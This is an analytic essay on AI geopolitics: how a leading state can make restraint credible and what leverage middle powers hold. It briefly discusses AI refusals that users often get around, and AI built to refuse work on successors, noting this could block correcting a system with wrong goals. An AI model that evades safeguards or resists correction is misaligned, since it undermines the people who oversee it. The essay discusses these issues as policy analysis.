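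Nuclear history offers some support for this. The United States offered only the lopsided terms of the Baruch Plan while it alone had the bomb. Nuti thinks the two superpowers later began to enforce non-proliferation together mainly because the Soviet Union was approaching parity. These two episodes are weak evidence, and the later one did not require either side to disarm.

The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests the opposite, since its front-runner expects to win at the slower pace too. The results differ because the regimes affect the lead differently. If both sides slow down equally, the leader keeps its position and gives up little, whereas a permanent halt takes away the prize. A state that is far ahead is therefore more likely to pay for a slower pace than for a ban. Its rival may prefer the ban because it denies the leader that prize.

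The value of 100 for dominance may also be too high. If nuclear weapons would still protect China from an American superintelligence, as Fearon's argument suggests, dominance might be worth only 50, and the leading state would support the regime unless its chance of winning exceeded 80%.

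## How a leading state can make its restraint believable

A leading state that accepts limits today may be much stronger in five years. The other members of the regime know this, and will keep their side only if they expect the leader not to exploit them later, for instance by cutting them off or rewriting the rules. A commitment is credible when others expect a state to keep it because breaking it would be impossible or would harm that state. In Powell's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because its rising rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. A weaker state facing a leading AI power usually cannot attack, but it can refuse to join, or join and keep a second supplier in reserve.

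### Institutions that bind the victor

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) compares how the winners of great wars dealt with this problem in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A newly powerful victor can dominate other states, abandon them, or build an order that they accept. An accepted order would serve the victor longest, but weaker states will not join it while they fear domination or abandonment. Ikenberry argues that the victor can calm both fears by tying itself into institutions that are hard to leave. It gives up some freedom of action, and in return the others agree to arrangements that favour it for decades. The institutions also limit what any member can do with a temporary advantage, so members can lose a dispute without fearing that they will lose everything.

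Ikenberry's main evidence comes from the years 1944 to 1951, when the United States led the founding of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions for money and finance, NATO, and several alliances in Asia. The United States was more dominant than any earlier victor and built more institutions. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many observers expected Germany and Japan to start balancing against the United States. A decade later neither country had done so, although the United States was further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been in three centuries.

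Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making their restraint believable because other governments can watch their politics and lobby within them. Britain's attempt in 1815 failed largely because the states around it could not bind themselves. Tsar Alexander of Russia, for example, ran a highly personal and eccentric foreign policy. Ikenberry admits that after 1945 the United States tried to bind other states while staying as free as possible itself.

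Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that such institutions limit a dominant state at all. He continued the argument a year later with Jervis and Nau in *Institutionalized Disagreement*. Schweller objects that an institution cannot bind strong states if it is independent of them, and binds only weak states if the strong control it. He thinks America's allies trusted its intentions, and that this trust kept them from turning against it and made the institutions last. Glaser (2019) adds that a powerful state cannot effectively restrict its own use of force once the stakes are high enough. He also points out that Ikenberry's theory barely covers rivals outside the institutions, such as the Soviet Union during the Cold War and, for the most part, China today.

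Robert Jervis argues that an institution may influence what a major power wants and which tools it has before the moment of decision, though he concedes that it will not hold that power back when the moment comes. West Germany did not build nuclear weapons, in large part because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. The British, German and American armed forces neglected chemical weapons between the world wars, which made these weapons much less attractive to their governments during the Second World War. If Jervis is right, a rule that stops a leading state from developing a dangerous AI capability is more likely to survive a crisis than a rule about how it may use one.

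The theory also applies only if the victor has a reason to bind itself. Henry Nau quotes Ikenberry's explanation that the victor's power has started to decline, so it wants rules that will preserve its benefits. The founders of Intelsat likewise expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A state whose lead in AI is growing lacks that motive.

Later events have challenged the theory. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) considers how well it holds up after the Iraq War and the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order. CSIS describes overseas raids and threats of land grabs in the first year of Trump's second term. The institutions of the 1940s probably made American power easier for other states to live with for a long time, but they could not guarantee that a later government would value them.

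### What a growing lead does to a promise

Repeated dealings, which can keep two states sharing the cost of a regime, can also keep a leader honest without any institution. Suppose that the leader gets R in every period in which everyone cooperates. If it exploits the others it gets T once, and P in every period after that, because they stop cooperating for good. Let w be the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1. Cooperation is at least as good as exploitation if

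w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The table uses T = 10 and R = 6.

| What the leader gets after a breakdown (P) | Weight on the future it needs (w) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | No weight below 1 is enough |

Exploiting the others always brings the leader an extra 4 immediately. The leader then loses 4 in every later period if P is 2, 1 if P is 5, and nothing if P is 6.

A growing lead raises P, the leading state's payoff if cooperation breaks down. The United States would suffer badly today if the Netherlands stopped supplying lithography machines and South Korea stopped supplying memory. If American companies learned to make both, or American AI learned to do without them, a breakdown would hurt the United States much less. Its promise of restraint would become less believable as its power grew, even if its character and intentions stayed the same.

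If other states expect P to reach 6 in five years, they have reason to start preparing now, even if the leader has behaved perfectly so far. They could also try to make cooperation more attractive to the leader. With P at 5, raising the leader's share from 6 to 8 lowers the weight it needs from 0.8 to 0.4. But the other states may have to give up the extra 2 themselves in exchange for the leader's reliability.

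Ikenberry expects a larger gap in power to make binding easier, because a stronger victor can offer more and weaker states have more to fear without a bargain. This need not contradict the calculation. The American lead in 1945 was huge but bound to shrink as Europe and Japan recovered, whereas a lead in AI might grow. Washington therefore stood to lose more from a breakdown with each year that passed.

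### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call using that advantage to threaten another country's survival "trampling", and they define restraint as deciding not to trample others despite being able to. They argue that this would serve American interests by reducing the risk of a preventive attack. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

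Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a country's behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and a penalty that looks large now may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. The second, the type-shift problem, is that a government's aims may change, either because new people take office or because overwhelming power tempts those already there.

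A state can try to overcome these problems with costly signals, which are actions whose cost reveals its intentions or changes its incentives. The four kinds differ in when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later conduct.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk |
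| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI models follow published rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A continuing budget for the same research |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds as security |

Sunk and instalment costs do not work well as signals of restraint. A state that plans to dominate its rivals has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid being attacked before it is ready, so it will accept costs at least as high to look restrained. In the model Patell and Guest use, any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state from sending the signal would deter the restrained state too.

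Their appendix on tying hands shows how large a penalty would have to be. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and state B must decide whether to attack first without knowing if A is aggressive. War would cost each of them c. If A later uses its advantage, an aggressive A gains V and pays a penalty m for breaking its word, so it ends up with V − m. If it holds back, it gets 0. An aggressive A therefore holds back only if

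m ≥ V

When this condition holds, both kinds of state make the pledge, neither breaks it, and B has no reason to attack. B can't learn from the pledge which kind of state it faces, because both would make it. The pledge works only because the penalty for breaking it makes restraint the better choice even for an aggressive state. If dominance is worth 50, a penalty of 30 is too small, because the state would still gain 20 by breaking the pledge.

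Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could be large enough to deter it from breaking a promise of restraint. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profited. Governments usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need to deal with the others.

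By the same inequality, smaller abuses are easier to deter, and these matter more to most members of a regime. If a leader would gain only 5 by withholding models from an ally, as Washington withheld two from all foreigners in June 2026, a penalty of 6 is enough to stop it. Lost customers and a delayed shipment of chipmaking machines might add up to that much. Weaker states may therefore be able to use trade to hold a leader to its ordinary promises, even if they have no way to hold it to a promise not to seek dominance.

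Changes of government weaken even a well-designed penalty. Suppose B would lose c by going to war and L by being trampled, and there is a chance p that A's restrained government gives way to one that would trample B regardless of the penalty. B then holds off from war only if p ≤ c/L. If c is 20 and L is 100, p must not exceed 20%. If each American presidential election had a 10% chance of producing such a government, the chance that at least one had done so would be 19% after two elections and 27% after three, so B would be reassured for about eight years.

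### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantees are meant to make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to trample anyone, so that its restraint would not depend on what it stood to lose. American developers could build AI without the abilities that would bring a decisive advantage, such as designing radically new weapons. They could also build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them to gain that advantage, whoever gives the order. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would need no other reassurance.

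No leading state can yet make its rivals certain that its AI will refuse to help with weapons. Developers cannot make models refuse reliably, and users often get around the refusals. A rival would also have to be sure that the leading state had no hidden systems. Even an AI that never helped with weapons could make discoveries in physics or biology that an army then turned into weapons.

AI systems also help build their successors, which might not have the same guarantee. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to work on a successor that lacks it. This would be extremely hard to achieve, and it could be dangerous, because developers may need to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Someone could also use this technique to make bad principles permanent.

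### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest propose several measures that need no major technical breakthrough. They expect each to be too weak alone, but hope that several together might reassure a rival.

Private assurances from diplomats prove little, because a state with no intention of restraining itself could give the same ones. Regular talks would still let American officials find out whether other states believe them while there is time to do more to convince them. Each new administration could also renew the promise of restraint, which would help a little with the worry that a later government will have different intentions.

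Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. The United States has pledged such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A government could have the passage removed, so Patell and Guest propose adding audits, limits on who may use model versions without it, and a public procedure for changing it. Hardware that blocks particular capabilities, such as the sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues designed, would not restrict the general research ability that could lead to new weapons.

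Other measures concern who decides on the use of force. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting sovereignty and adopt a policy of never striking first with AI-derived weapons. The Pentagon currently has to inform only a few members and staff of Congress about some of its most secret programmes, and it could give up that exception for weapons developed with AI. Congress could demand a larger part in decisions to go to war, but the law would have to cover strikes by AI-run systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. A 2014 bill might not apply to such strikes, because it covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. The rules on covert action also have gaps, since a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders and keep renewing that limit.

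Laws of this kind reassure a rival only if presidents obey them. The Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, and earlier administrations made similar claims about Libya and Syria. New rules for AI-derived weapons might even alarm other countries by suggesting that such weapons would soon exist.

A promise that covered only the government's own systems would also leave a large gap, because American companies build the most capable AI. Foreign governments may not see much difference between those companies' systems and the government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

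### Hostages and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three much more speculative mechanisms. The first is escrow, in which an independent party holds assets that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. If the custodian returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then to break its promise. Chips avoid this problem because they can stay in a foreign data centre indefinitely while their owner uses them remotely. Plan A proposes American data centres in Mongolia, which would work similarly.

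The amount in escrow would have to satisfy m ≥ V, and AI might make the owner so rich that it no longer cared about the loss. A state with overwhelming military power might also take its assets back by force. A custodian could make this harder by destroying the assets at the first sign of an attack on anyone, so that the aggressor would have to strike the custodian and the main target at the same time.

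An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could remove this limit, and that such weapons made up enough of the American arsenal for the limit to matter. The weapon would also need to detect attacks correctly, even though both its owner and its enemies would have reason to fool it. A weapon that disables itself outside a permitted area would be simpler and harder to fool, because it only has to check its location. Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop individual officers from launching them without authorisation, but the government can still open these locks.

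Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets, such as military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a legal version of this, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue their suspension. A false alarm could be disastrous for the country that accepted such a mechanism, but a president who could cancel the penalty after a false alarm could also cancel it after a real attack.

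Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any such loss of sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should. If it ever did, chip escrow would probably come first, because the technology exists and the owner can keep using the chips.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

Restraint is hardest to make believable to a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. Real governments are much less sure. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one to override other countries' interests. They may also expect to catch up later, so a promise of restraint would only have to last until then.

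Suppose again that B attacks if it puts its overall chance of being trampled above 20%. If B is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, Washington must persuade it that the chance of misuse is no higher than 20%. But if B sees only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would then be the one to gain it, the combined chance is 30%. Washington then only has to persuade B that the chance of misuse is no higher than two in three, and even modest measures might do that.

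But this doubt can disappear quickly. If new AI systems convinced B that a decisive advantage was 90% likely to be possible, the combined chance would rise to 54%, and B would tolerate at most a 37% chance of misuse. Measures that were enough one year could be too weak the next. A leader that hopes to rely on modest promises should make them early and use the time to build stronger ones.

### Trust or deterrence

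Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend mutual deterrence, start from the assumption that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" (quoted in Patell and Guest). Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately.

The two sides nearly agree about the hardest case. Patell and Guest accept that their nearer-term measures would probably not satisfy a rival that was sure of both American dominance and American aggression. The two sides disagree more about the years before that, when a rival is still uncertain and a better opinion of American intentions could stop it from attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja's distrust seems justified once one state has built superintelligence. Applied to the present, it rules out too much, because the alternative they recommend also depends on governments reading each other's intentions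 correctly.

Deterrence can make a promise more believable. A leader whose data centres are open to sabotage would get less if cooperation broke down, so P is low and cooperation is easier to sustain. If the leader protects them completely, it removes the danger but also loses this source of credibility. However, a rival that carries out sabotage destroys much of the trust that restraint was supposed to create. States with no means of sabotage must rely on whatever else the leader still needs from them.

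### What evidence would show that a promise is credible

If these arguments are right, a leading state's restraint is believable under five conditions. Each would leave evidence that other governments could look for.

| Condition | Evidence that it is met |
|---|---|
| A breakdown would still be costly for the leader | It continues to buy essential machines, chips or memory abroad and has no domestic replacement close to production |
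| Exploiting others would bring a limited gain | Inspectors confirm caps on its most dangerous capabilities; rivals' own military reviews find that their nuclear forces would survive |
| The penalty does not depend on the leader's goodwill | Others physically hold chips or keys that it needs, and have shown in a test that they can withhold them |
| The promise survives a change of government | It is in a law or treaty, and an administration that opposed it has nevertheless complied when this was inconvenient |
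| Others would notice a breach in time to respond | Inspectors have found undeclared work in trials, including trials at military sites and private companies |

The conditions can partly replace one another. A small penalty is enough to deter a leader that would gain little from exploitation, and a penalty that others control matters less if the leader depends on them anyway. The last condition, timely detection, is harder to do without, because others cannot punish a breach if they discover it after the leader has become too strong to punish.

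The evidence is strongest for the first condition, since no American company can replace ASML's most advanced machines or TSMC's factories. It is weakest for the third and fourth, because no other government holds anything comparable to an American deposit of chips, and the White House accord of September 2026 is not binding even within the United States. Weighted voting in a joint project could help with the third condition, but only if the other members also had physical control over something the leader needed. A government that wanted others to trust it might deliberately keep some of its dependence on foreign suppliers, although its security officials would have good reasons to advise against this.

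## What weaker states can refuse, demand and build

A leading state has little reason to keep its promises to states that have nothing to withhold from it, but every state can at least withhold its consent. A government that accepts a regime will inspect its own data centres and pay for the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that if a government obeys only out of fear, the leading state has to watch it and force it to comply, and has the resources to do this for only a few states.

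When weaker states consent to the regime, they also leave fewer havens, countries where a developer can do what others forbid. Suppose that 30 countries could each host a forbidden project. If each independently has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 4%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 74%. For now such a project also needs many thousands of chips, so the few states that supply them can do much to prevent havens by withholding chips. Better algorithms will reduce the number of chips needed, and the consent of small states will then matter more.

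In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that serves its members badly. They can leave ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). A state can exit an AI regime by withdrawing or by joining a rival's system. It can also build the technology itself, alone or with partners. A member's complaints carry more weight when it could leave. But Hirschman noticed that the members with the best alternatives often leave first, and the organisation then loses its most effective critics. If Germany and Canada had a frontier model of their own, they could bargain harder with Washington, but they might also care less about the terms that Kenya gets.

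### Customers

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October commentary for Project Syndicate by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. They want middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to set safety conditions for access to their combined markets. Developers would have to test models before release and admit independent auditors. This would put trade pressure on companies, which need foreign customers even when their government does not need foreign partners. Trager and colleagues would instead put trade pressure on states, an approach that is weakest against a dominant power.

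Suppose the tests and audits cost a developer 5 a year, and it earns 3 a year in each of ten countries. No single country can make compliance worthwhile, but the ten together can, because the developer would lose 30 a year by staying out of all of them.

The countries would also be worse off while the developer stayed out. If they lose 20 by going without the model and gain 10 from safer models, the threat is worth making only if the developer is more than two-thirds likely to give in. The loss could be large if the model finds security holes, since hospitals and banks would have to do without it while attackers might still have it. Chatham House reports that recent advances in AI have made middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity, and argues from earlier cyber crises that they are stronger when they work together.

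The European Union has the most experience of setting rules for foreign technology companies, but its record on AI is discouraging. Chatham House finds that the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of other countries to follow EU standards, has yet to appear in AI. Industry pressure and fear of an American backlash have made European governments more cautious, and France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's own requirements for general-purpose models. Regulators also lack resources. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, less than the largest private laboratories spend in a week. LaForge and Orr propose that governments share test facilities and fund safety institutes together, which would help with the lack of resources but would not reduce the fear of an American backlash.

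President Macron of France supports the same kind of condition. He told a UN summit in November that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before they get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the Call, which dates from 9 November 2026. Developers promise to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways of shutting them down, while governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The promises are so general that most developers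 could meet them without changing much if governments made them a condition of sale.

Control over market access also gives buyers the least influence over systems that nobody sells. A developer could use a dangerous model for its own research for months before offering any product. To review that research, auditors would have to examine the company as well as the model it wants to sell.

### Chips, sites and people

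A few middle powers have more leverage. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could stop supplying the machines, memory and materials that American companies need. Forethought discusses a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which these countries would keep supplying the United States in return for continued access to its best models. The United States might drop the deal once it had superintelligence, so Forethought suggests giving the allies kill switches, at a much later stage, that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. A government that refuses binding rules at home is very unlikely to accept that. The allies would do better to ask for smaller guarantees now, while American companies still depend on their supplies.

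Electricity and building land give a country less influence, because many others can offer them. If Norway demanded safety audits in return for a site, a developer could go to Canada or the Gulf. The host has more leverage once the data centre is running, because the developer cannot move the building or its grid connection. But the developer can remove the chips, and other developers will remember how the host behaved. Hosts would have to agree on common terms before construction to gain much influence from supplying land and electricity.

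Skilled people are even harder for a government to use as leverage, because it cannot withdraw them. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California, so it measures how many researchers these countries might attract, not how many they have.

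Weaker states can also offer neutrality, which neither leading state can provide for itself. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, lists independent evaluation of models and neutral verification of agreements among their possible roles. But neutrality gives them influence only if the two leading states want an agreement.

### The leaders' call

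At the 2026 UN General Assembly, 135 leaders spoke about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 21 September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway published the most specific joint demand so far.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. LaForge and Orr describe it as a call by more than 30 political leaders for an international AI agency, but its wording is more cautious. The signatories also ask companies for mandatory tests before release, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. *World leaders call for global oversight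 of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the call is not binding and names no thresholds.

The first 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the Netherlands, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the start. Neither did India, Japan, South Korea or Brazil, so South Africa was the only non-European country on LaForge and Orr's list that did. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards.

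The signatories' next step may be a modest pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested it after the signatories met online in October, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The scheme would include near misses, which airlines already study to prevent crashes. Governments could start it without the United States or China, but Australia's late discovery of the Medicare intrusion suggests that it would be far more useful if American companies contributed.

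### The Oxford blueprint

In a blueprint that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers build frontier AI together. They call the possible members "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing power but not enough to keep up alone. They name no founding members. The project would have a few main sites and share costs and licences according to what each member contributed. Appointed managers could act quickly under the members' oversight.

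The case for weaker states building frontier models jointly rests on the drawbacks of the alternatives. A country that relies on American or Chinese models can lose access to them or have to accept worse terms, while a country that avoids them falls behind economically and militarily. Open models give only partial relief if the leading states restrict their publication. Separate national projects would each have to pay the same enormous fixed costs. A joint project would let countries share those costs, since a training run costs the same however many countries use the result.

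The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Abecassis and colleagues think bridge powers can meet these costs. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to computing centres, including five "gigafactories" due by 2027 with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The project would also bet on new methods and on customers, such as hospitals and ministries, that care more about reliability than about the latest model.

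Other forecasts that the blueprint cites are much higher. Amodei expected single runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with the blueprint's $1.15 billion, and Belfield put the largest cluster of 2028 at $10–100 billion. If costs keep rising at the blueprint's own rate of 1.9-fold a year, the largest cluster will cost about $74 billion in 2030, and the EU's €20 billion would buy roughly a third of it. The five gigafactories together, even with chips twice as fast as Nvidia's H100, would have less computing power than the Colossus 2 data centre alone. The members could train a large model, but they would struggle to train its successors at the pace of the American companies.

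A more serious doubt is whether the partners could keep getting the chips. According to the blueprint's notes, sufficient computing power in practice means American-made processors, and the plan assumes continued access to them. A government willing to cut its allies off from a model could also refuse to sell chips to a project meant to replace that model. The partners would have some protection if they included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which could threaten an embargo in return.

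Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, doubts that middle powers are organised for a frontier AI project of their own, since they have tried for years without getting close to the frontier. He takes the motive seriously, though, because in his view Washington barely considered its allies when it shut down the model Fable 5 in June over domestic cybersecurity. He would still prefer that middle powers build leverage and negotiate secure access, and turn to their own project only if the frontier proves decisive and the United States unreliable.

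Brookings recommends a smaller collective effort that preserves choice and bargaining power and focuses on AI for factories and critical infrastructure, where American platforms are less entrenched. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes a more ambitious, EU-led group with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Judging by the blueprint's own figures, the smaller effort looks like the safer use of public money. Abecassis and colleagues can answer that even a failed attempt would leave its members with more researchers, better data and officials who understand frontier systems.

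A third frontier programme would also change the prospects for a regime. Its members would know enough to judge the leading states' claims, and Washington and Beijing would have more reason to listen to them. But the members would also be competing with the leading states, and a treaty that capped training runs would stop their project just as it was catching up.

### Where they can make demands

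Weaker states have several places to press their case, none of which can yet bind a frontier developer.

| Forum | Who takes part | Status | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 | Assess evidence in regular reports; it cannot make rules |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Created with the panel; the UN scheduled meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | Let governments compare policies |
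| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any interested state, under China's proposal | China proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely seat | Promote shared development and coordinate rules |
| Geneva AI summit | Governments, companies and researchers | Due in June 2027 | Produce voluntary declarations |

Every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue, but the UN usually works by consensus, and Chatham House warns that this tends to limit agreements to what the least willing member will accept. The panel avoids that problem because its experts do not negotiate for governments. States will not agree on a limit while they disagree about the danger, so a respected common assessment could be more useful than another declaration. However, the panel cannot make developers hand over information, and its mandate excludes military AI.

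China's organisation would suit governments that care most about access to technology, but it would also give Beijing an advantage as founder and host. LaForge and Orr prefer the Geneva summit, where they hope middle powers will arrive with a common programme and agree on clear red lines. A smaller group can move faster there than at the UN, but the countries left out would have less reason to respect the result.

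The UN and Barbados began another process at Bridgetown in November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments there to draw up a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country basic computing power. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the organisers did not seek a treaty. It also cites a UN official as saying that rich countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and poor countries have six. While this shortage lasts, many governments could join a regime in good faith and still be unable to enforce it.

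Having many forums gives governments more chances to be heard, but it also lets a leading state favour whichever one imposes the fewest obligations on it. Chatham House expects lasting international rules only after a crisis makes inaction worse for states than cooperation. The break-ins of 2026 have led to more meetings and pledges, but no binding limit yet.

### Two suppliers: more choice or two regimes?

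Rival American and Chinese offers can improve a weaker state's terms. Suppose Washington would offer terms worth up to 6 to have a country in its system, and Beijing up to 4. Washington might offer almost nothing if it were the only bidder, but Beijing's bid forces it to offer at least 4. India benefited from this kind of rivalry in the 1950s, when it got steelworks from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain. A country with a second supplier is also safer from sudden suspensions, and its complaints carry more weight because it can leave. To leave, it has to be able to move its data and software to the other system, which is why Brookings strongly emphasizes portability.

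The opposite view is that the two powers will divide the world between them. Bremmer (2026) warns that unless middle powers act, Washington and Beijing will lock in bilateral deals on infrastructure, digital systems and security across the developing world, and that others will then find it much harder to check them. Competition could also erode safety. If the American offer is worth 10 to a country but comes with inspections that reduce its value by 2, and the Chinese offer is worth 7 without inspections, the country chooses the American one, for a net 8. If Beijing raises its offer to 9, Washington has to offer more or drop the inspections, and dropping them does Washington no harm at first. Each bloc could end up supervising its own followers loosely, with nobody inspecting both leading states.

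Either outcome is possible, depending on what the suppliers compete over. Airbus and Boeing compete for every large order, but neither can win one by skipping safety certification. Weaker states could set a similar limit on AI suppliers by demanding the same tests of American and Chinese models. Buyers could still choose between suppliers, but neither supplier could gain by offering laxer terms.

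The ten countries in the earlier example could enforce a modest standard even if eight of them dropped the condition, because the other two would still be worth 6 to a developer whose tests cost 5. If a strict standard cost the developer 20, seven of the ten would have to keep the condition, and each would know that it could get the next model sooner by dropping it.
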